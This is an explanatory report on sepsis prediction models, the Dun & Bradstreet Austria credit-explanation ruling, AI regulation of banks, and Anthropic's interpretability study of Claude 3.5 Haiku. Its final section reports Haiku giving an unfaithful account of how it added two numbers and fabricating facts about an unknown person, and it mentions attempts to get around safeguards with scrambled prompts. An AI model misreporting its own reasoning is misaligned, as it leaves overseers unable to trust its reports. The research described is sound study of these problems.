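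Results from other hospitals varied widely. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 encounters in two county emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions.

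### The revised model

Epic released a second version in August 2022. It had begun the work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version uses the international consensus definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. It also replaces the single formula with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A person can read any one tree but will struggle to follow their combined effect.

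The more complicated model performed better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the study supported the company's figures. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

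| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The lead times apply only to the cases the model caught. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first acted, the AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the new version does much more than repeat clinicians' suspicions. Most of its alerts are still false, as expected for a rare condition. A separate test, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found about six false alerts for each true one.

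Two features of the four-site study may overstate the model's performance. The study left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on the score at that point. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. The Sepsis-3 definition also relies partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so the model may have helped create some of the cases it was credited with predicting. The sepsis rate did not change after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably not large. The study did not examine whether fewer patients died.

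As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Which hospitals test their tools

Different hospitals needed thresholds of 14 and 37 to reach the same sensitivity, so one hospital can't simply copy another's settings. It has to test the model on its own patients, and many hospitals don't. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got them from the supplier of their record software. Among hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias.

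The US health department's technology policy office found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier (ASTP, 2025). Most of these hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after introduction, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital can therefore truthfully report that it evaluates its AI even if it checks only one model out of ten.

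Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. A hospital that buys a model because it has no data scientists is also less able to test it.

Small hospitals also have too few sepsis cases to measure the model's accuracy precisely, a problem that money wouldn't solve. A hospital with 1,000 stays a year and the 3.3% sepsis rate of the four-site study would see 33 cases a year. If the model caught 20 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 44% and 75%. The hospital would need several years of data for a precise estimate, and Epic might update the model in the meantime. Pooling results with similar hospitals would help if they all used the same version of the model and the same definition of sepsis.

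### What the regulator checks

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, doesn't fill this gap. Some predictive models used in hospitals fall outside its device rules, and the survey data that Nong and colleagues used can't show how many, as MedTech Dive notes. The Michigan team cited loose federal regulation as one reason sepsis algorithms had spread so quickly.

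The FDA has authorised sepsis tools from some of Epic's competitors. One of these tools, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, had an AUC of 0.81 in an external test, according to *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*. Bayesian Health, a company with origins at Johns Hopkins University, announced clearance for another in 2026, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*.

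Once a device is on the market, its maker must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to. The maker must also generally return to the FDA before making a significant change, although since 2022 US law has allowed the maker and the FDA to agree in advance on a plan for specified updates. These rules don't require hospitals to measure a tool's accuracy on their own patients. Injury reports also work better for a broken pump than for a missed alert, because when a patient dies of sepsis, the disease seems enough to explain the death.

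### Tested accuracy or explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether a system's accuracy has held up in testing than about whether anyone can explain its outputs. He says people expect explanations from experts partly because they have fields such as structural engineering in mind. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the relevant causes well. Medical knowledge is much patchier. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood.

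London adds that convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. If doctors reject a more accurate system because they can't interpret it, some patients will go undiagnosed as a result. He would instead restrict each system to the specific task it has passed tests on, compare it with ordinary care in prospective trials, and keep checking it afterwards.

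Epic's two models fit this argument. Customers could read the first model's formula, but the model still ranked patients poorly. The second model is harder to interpret but performs better. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the wider debate, similarly finds a compelling case against unexplainable systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

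But a test shows only how a model performed in one place at one time. London accepts this and calls for tests on varied data and continued reassessment, but somebody has to carry them out. In an editorial that accompanied the Michigan study, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente worried that complex models might make local testing too difficult to do. The 2026 study suggests that large health systems, at least, can do it, because the only data a tester needs are the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, though staff, time and enough cases are harder to get.

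Explanation can also help people choose the right test. London discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The rating was correct because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who needed that care would have been dangerous. Epic's first model had a similar flaw, because an antibiotic order raised a patient's score even though a doctor was already treating the patient. Kamran and colleagues warn that models that use treatments as inputs are especially prone to this flaw. A hospital that knows its model uses antibiotic orders can exclude the scores produced after those orders and check how accurate the remaining scores are.

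## The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling: explaining a credit score in law and in practice

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, rated her too poor a risk. A hospital can check a sepsis score against the outcomes of thousands of patients, but a refused customer has only one decision and wants to know the reason for it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice settled what explanation EU law entitles her to, but companies still have to work out how to produce one.

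### How the case arose

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people rights when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid these rules just by arguing that it only supplies a number and the phone company makes the decision.

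The customer complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached her credit score. The company challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019. It had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, but the judges found that this did not let her understand its method. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, declined because it considered that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling. She challenged the refusal in court, and in 2022 the Vienna court hearing her case asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" has to contain.

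The explanation was also probably false. The information Dun & Bradstreet sent the customer indicated that she had very good credit, but the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the woman would need to check the company's account. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. It also included the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test whether the company had really used that formula.

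### What the Court required

The Court of Justice held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a concise and easily understood form. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The company must explain this even if the calculation is complex.

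Sending the customer a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. It also held that if the Vienna court confirms that the good result Dun & Bradstreet reported differed from the assessment that led to the refusal, the company must explain why. The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so the Vienna court still has to apply the ruling to her case.

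These requirements are hard to meet together. The explanation must be "concise" but also faithful to what was "actually applied", and a short account of a model with hundreds of factors has to leave out nearly everything. The judgment gives companies little help in choosing what to leave out. The customer also cannot tell from a few plain sentences whether the explanation is false, which is why the expert had asked for the formula and the comparison scores.

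The Court's ruling on trade secrets dealt with part of this problem. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that secrecy excused it from disclosing more, and Austrian law generally barred access where disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure protects other people's data, such as the comparison scores. The Wisconsin judges who allowed the use of COMPAS could not verify its vendor's method, but a European judge in a case like this one can require the company to hand over its method, though the judge may still need an expert to make sense of it.

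### Dividing a score among its factors

One common way to explain a score is to divide it among the factors that went into it. Suppose a lender looks only at monthly income $m$, in thousands of euros, and years at the current address $y$:

$$f(m, y) = 8 + 18m + 2y + 2my$$

The last term makes each factor worth more when the other is high. The lender accepts anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns €1,500 and has lived at her address for a year gets 40 points, so the lender refuses her. A typical customer, who earns €2,000 and has lived at the same address for six years, gets 80.

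How much of the 40-point gap comes from income depends on the order in which the lender changes the factors. Starting from the typical customer, changing the income to €1,500 lowers the score by 15 points, from 80 to 65. But if the lender changes the address first, the score falls to 50, and the lower income then lowers it by only 10 more.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team whose members contribute different amounts depending on who else is there. His answer was to average each member's contribution over every possible order of joining. For a model with $n$ factors, the share of factor $i$ is

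$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all factors, and $S$ is any group of factors that excludes $i$. The value $v(S)$ is the score when the factors in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the typical customer's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ come before $i$. With two factors, the fraction is always one half.

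| Factor | Effect if changed first | Effect if changed second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 65 − 80 = −15 | 40 − 50 = −10 | −12.5 |
| Years at address | 50 − 80 = −30 | 40 − 65 = −25 | −27.5 |

The two values add up to −40, the whole gap. The lender can tell the applicant that, compared with a typical customer, her recent move lowered her score by 27.5 points and her income lowered it by 12.5.

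Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets a short list of reasonable conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and a factor that never changes the result must get nothing. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the idea to machine learning in a method called SHAP, which became one of the most widely used tools of its kind. The full calculation soon requires a lot of computing, because 20 factors already form more than a million groups. The software therefore estimates the values from a sample of groups, or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

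### The change that would have reversed the decision

An applicant may care less about the division of points than about what would have got her accepted. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed answering that question with counterfactual explanations, which they designed with the GDPR in mind. A program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that reverses the decision:

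$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 50$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's real data, $x'$ is an altered version, and $d$ measures how far apart they are. If the same applicant's address doesn't change, her score is $10 + 20m$, which reaches 50 when $m = 2$. The lender can write to her: "With an income of €2,000 a month instead of €1,500, we would have accepted you."

If her income stays at €1,500, the score is $35 + 5y$, so three years at the same address would also have been enough. Which change is smaller depends on how many euros the lender treats as equal to a year, which can't be determined mathematically.

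Counterfactual explanations come closest to what the Court suggested. A company can find them with black-box access to its vendor's model, and each one reveals little about the formula, so trade-secret disputes should be less common.

LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, approximates the model near one applicant with a simpler model. It runs the original model on many slightly altered applications and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. For this applicant, the sum would add about 2 points for another €100 a month and about 5 for another year at the address. Researchers also look for reasons in a neural network's activations, as they have with the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, but an applicant and her lawyer have no access to the activations.

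### How explanations disagree and mislead

The Shapley values above depend on the choice of typical customer. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who earns €3,000, has lived at their current address for two years and scores 78 points. Income now accounts for −31.5 points and the address for only −6.5. The applicant, the formula and her score are the same, and the arithmetic is correct both times, but the main reason for the refusal has changed. A lender that didn't want to discuss people's addresses could choose the second comparison.

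Explanation methods can also disagree with each other about which factors mattered most, and even about whether a factor helped or hurt. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that this happened often when they compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of model and four data sets, including one of German credit applications. When the researchers asked data scientists how they resolved such conflicts, many relied on rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method.

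Some disagreement between the methods is harmless because they answer different questions. The income counterfactual and the first set of Shapley values are both true of the invented lender, although one involves only income and the other puts most of the weight on the address. But people can be misled when they use the answer to one question to answer another. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for fairly flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising one factor slightly would raise the score.

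A company can also deliberately make these tools produce misleading explanations. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or sex, and designed them so that LIME and SHAP would often miss it. Both tools test a model on artificial applications, many of which don't resemble any real person's. The researchers trained a detector to recognise the artificial ones. The model discriminated against real applicants but switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector flagged an application as artificial, so the explanations often pointed to the factor used in that rule. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP. It requires intent, but the Dun & Bradstreet case shows that a company's explanation can differ from its actual assessment.

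Counterfactuals also have a weakness, which Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan described in 2020: changing one fact about a person's life usually changes others. Suppose the refused applicant moves to another city for a job that pays exactly €2,000. She has now lived at her address for zero years, so her score is 44 and the lender refuses her again. The original statement was true, but it assumed that her address would stay the same. The lender may also have updated its model, which would make the statement out of date even if she had not moved.

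A judge or regulator with access to the model can catch some of these problems. The judge can require the company to disclose the comparison customer along with the Shapley values, and an expert can run the altered application through the real model to see whether it is accepted. Slack's trick is harder to catch because the expert would have to test the model on realistic applications that differ only in the suspect factor.

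### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on such tools. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she urged people to stop explaining black boxes and use models that a person can read from the start. She reasons that an explanation that matched a complex model in every case would amount to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If explanations are right 90% of the time, one applicant in ten gets a false one and has no way of knowing.

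This argument works best against approximations such as LIME. The €2,000 counterfactual is exactly true of the lender's formula, though it doesn't describe most of it.

Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least for data in which each column has a clear meaning, such as age or income. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Her group trained a program to find short lists of rules. One list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a county in Florida. Anyone who reads the list can see that it treats young men more harshly than young women, and can object to this. The same difference would be much harder to discover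 in a secret formula.

The credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in 2018 in which teams had to build a black box from data on home-equity loans and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes they compared it with. Rudin argues that such results can be expected when many models fit the same data about equally well, because there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. She suspects that vendors prefer black boxes partly because a formula that fits on an index card is hard to sell.

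Simpler credit-scoring models are sometimes less accurate. In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data, and several complex methods beat logistic regression, the industry standard. The gains were mostly modest, but across millions of loans even a modest gain means fewer defaults, and it can let lenders approve people whom a less accurate model would refuse.

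The history of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk supports both sides. In the 1990s, a neural network trained on pneumonia patients had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose the regression for use on patients, giving up accuracy for readability. They had found the asthma error in a set of readable rules trained on the same data, and they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. But in 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to pneumonia data with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up one curve for each factor and a few for pairs of factors, and it did at least as well as the complex methods they tried. For photographs and free text, no readable model comes close to a neural network's accuracy.

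Rudin also proposed, more modestly, that anyone who sells a black box for such decisions should report how accurate a readable model is on the same task. This would show, case by case, what a lender gains from the complexity. Readable models also fit the Court's ruling well, because a lender that adds up points from a short table can show the applicant the points she received, which concisely explains the procedure it actually applied.

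### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Three of its articles are relevant to a case like the Austrian one, in which Dun & Bradstreet would be the provider (the Act's term for the developer) and the phone operator would be the deployer.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to inform deployers, but not the customer who is refused credit. Developers must design these systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. They must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where relevant, performance for particular groups of people.

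Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to build the system so that the people in charge can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. A later case, about Anthropic's AI agents, shows how human review works in practice.

Article 86 gives the customer a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a deployer bases the decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. It matters most when a person makes the final decision, because the GDPR right in the Austrian case concerns decisions made without human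 involvement. But the customer has to ask the phone operator, which may know little about the model, rather than the company that built it.

These duties have been postponed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, which Euronews (2025) said include assessing loan applications. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The leasing federation Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

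Articles 13 and 14 follow this timetable. The date for Article 86 is less certain. It is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so it would normally apply from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the delay covers the provisions that define the legal framework for such systems. Until December 2027, a refused applicant has a safer claim under the GDPR. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules start, until their design changes significantly, so the new duties may not apply to some older credit models for years.

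### How bank supervisors treat models

Bank supervisors, by contrast, want explanations because they worry that a bank will lose money by trusting a wrong model. They therefore ask the bank to satisfy its own reviewers and examiners rather than the applicant.

Canada's rules are broader. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. Institutions should keep an inventory of every model that carries a real risk, rate that risk, and have someone independent of the developers review the model. They should also decide how explainable each model must be, depending on its purpose, its autonomy and its possible effect on customers.

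The same principles apply to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). When the industry asked about generative models, the regulator OSFI replied in the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23* that its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. Companies also asked whether they could leave out low-risk uses, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, and OSFI let them base the risk rating on how they use the model.

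OSFI was less flexible about vendors. Companies had asked for special treatment when a vendor won't provide documentation, and for permission to check vendor updates after they go live. OSFI made no allowance for uncooperative vendors and granted no general grace period, though institutions may set up exceptions for limited uses. A bank that can't get adequate documentation for a credit model therefore has to press the vendor or reconsider using the model.

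The United States moved the other way. Since April 2011, its main guidance had been SR 11-7, a letter issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The letter predated generative AI in banks and defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin written specifically for examiners of credit-scoring models.

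The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still covers ordinary credit models, including machine-learning ones. Under it, banks should compare predictions with outcomes and have qualified, independent people challenge each model. If the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, they may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. But the guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. It explicitly excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing fast.

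The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI, and focuses mainly on generative systems and agents, including those that make credit decisions. It advises examiners to look at what could go wrong rather than at how advanced the technology is, since a simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts memos. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when rating a use of AI, and notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

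| | Canada: E-23 | US: revised guidance | US: OCC examiner framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2027 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
| Institutions | All federally regulated financial institutions | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets | Banks that the OCC supervises |
| Generative AI | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| Explainability | Each institution sets requirements for its models | One possible way to check a model's design | One possible factor in rating risk |

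None of these documents entitles a refused applicant to an explanation. They could still help her indirectly, because a bank that has tested and documented its credit model has the material to give her one. The Canadian rules may also become stricter before they take effect. *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026) reported in October that OSFI was considering new minimum standards for banks because of risks from the most advanced models and autonomous agents.

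## Claude 3.5 Haiku: reading a language model from the inside

A lender can replace a black-box model with a short table of points, but nobody knows how to write a readable model that answers questions in ordinary language. Researchers who want to know why a language model gave an answer have to study the network that training produced. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a detailed attempt to do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released five months earlier. The model's complexity made this difficult, even though Anthropic had all of the weights and could record every activation.

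### Why a single unit rarely means one thing

An obvious way to start is to pick one unit of the network, collect the inputs that make it most active and look for what they have in common. This worked fairly well on early image networks, where researchers found units for wheels and cars, but less well on language models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found a few units with a clear meaning, while the vast majority responded to many unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts.

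Two units are enough to represent three concepts in this way.

| Concept in the text | Activation of unit 1 | Activation of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Refunds | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rivers | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 reacts to all three concepts, so no single label fits it, but the two units together still identify the concept. Multiplying each activation by the French entry in its column and adding the results gives a score for how much "French" the activations contain. A French text scores 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, so setting negative scores to zero leaves only French.

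Concepts that occur together interfere with each other. A French text about refunds produces activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and both concepts then score 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once. Ordinary text meets this condition because most sentences are unrelated to most subjects.

### Separating activations into features

For a real model, nobody has the table. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train to work out something like it from recorded activations. It turns the list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of features $f$, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

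$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the pattern of activations that belongs to one feature, like a row of the table above, and has a fixed length. In the standard version, training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to make this quantity small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which grows as the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$ move away from the real ones. The second term penalizes active features, with weight $\lambda$.

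The example with two units shows why both terms are necessary. For a French text, setting the French feature to 1 and the other two to 0 rebuilds the activations exactly. Setting the French feature to 1.5 and the other two to 0.5 does too, because equal amounts of all three patterns cancel out. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first solution and $2.5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the one with a single active feature.

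The penalty also slightly distorts the result. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the total is lowest when the French feature is 0.9 rather than 1. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features for people to read but makes the copy less accurate.

The features have no labels after training, so a person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and suggests one. Researchers can then test the feature by changing how active it is. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

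### Tracing one answer

A list of features shows what a network represents at some point in the calculation, but not how it gets from the question to the answer. To follow the steps, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a replacement model in *Circuit Tracing*. A language model like Haiku has attention layers, which move information between token positions, and layers of ordinary units, which process the information at each position. The researchers replaced the ordinary units with features, which they trained with the same two-part objective, except that the features had to predict the output of each layer of ordinary units rather than reproduce their own input. The version for Haiku keeps the original attention layers and has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

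Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then used the method on Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one prompt, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Haiku correctly answered Austin.

1. The researchers run Haiku on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They run the replacement on the same prompt and add a correction wherever its output differs from Haiku's, so that the two match exactly. Nobody can interpret these corrections, which they call error nodes.
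3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and connects to feature $t$ with strength $w_{s \to t}$, its contribution is $a_s w_{s \to t}$. The result is an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others and the answer.
4. They delete the least influential parts. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.
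5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also contribute directly to "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to check it by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. They also swapped the Texas features for California ones, found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced.

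These checks are less precise than the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once. They also tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. Their predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later.

The method can also reveal why a model fabricates answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Haiku handles questions about people. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and features for well-known names suppress them. Haiku therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Haiku replied that Batkin plays chess. They think some fabrications arise in the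 same way without intervention, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has no other information about the person.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition suits this kind of research because researchers can test all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, the graph shows an approximate calculation and an exact one running in parallel.

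| Calculation | Features along the way | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | "Add something near 57", then "something near 36 plus something near 60" | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | "Ends in 9", then "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither result is enough alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1.

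The interventions mostly supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment shows that the last digit has its own path, but it does not fully explain how that path works.

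Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in text that contains no sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Haiku predict the publication year, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku in a chat to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it got the answer. Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this chat contained the same features as before, so the explanation was unfaithful, describing a correct way to add the numbers but not the one that produced the answer. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which Haiku learned to write explanations by imitating text where people describe the school method, but learned to add by a separate process.

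A user could not have noticed the problem, because both the answer and the explanation look right. For the same reason, the airline's engineer can't find out why her agent refunded £900 just by asking it. Haiku wrote this explanation after answering, whereas reasoning that a model writes before answering can at least influence the answer.

### What the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

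One reason is that the replacement is an imperfect copy. Its reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%. For a smaller research model, the uncorrected replacement chose the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest ones. Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained part "dark matter". It was especially large when they used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for password-stealing software. Haiku refused, but almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace the refusal to its source. This gap is unfortunate because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts.

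The graphs also take the attention layers as given. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that a feature had marked option B as correct, but not how the model had determined that 1945 was the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

The work is also slow. A trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one or two hours, but interventions take additional time. According to Anthropic's summary, prompts of only tens of words take a few hours of human effort. Each graph explains a single token of the answer. If the airline wanted one graph for each of its 100,000 monthly requests, at an hour apiece, it would need more than 600 full-time analysts, and they would learn little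 from about three-quarters of the graphs. These figures date from March 2025, when Anthropic already hoped that AI could take over some of the work.

Finding nothing suspicious in a graph is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety.

### Why each new model needs new work

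A feature's label applies only to the trained network it came from. Two models can represent Texas with completely different patterns of activations, because training starts from random weights and doesn't require them to end up with the same arrangement. To study a new model, researchers have to record new activations, train new features, label them and repeat the interventions.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how many hours it would take to train features for two of Google's small open-weight models on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

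| Model | Weights | Features | Training tokens | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The larger model has about 4.5 times as many weights, but its features take 18 times as much computation. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the larger run would cost about $11,500, which most companies could afford. But the largest open-weight models have more than a hundred times as many weights.

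Shared software saves some of the effort. In May 2025 Anthropic released a free library for making these graphs (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that it first supported Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, and later a Qwen model with 4 billion. Each model needed its own set of features.

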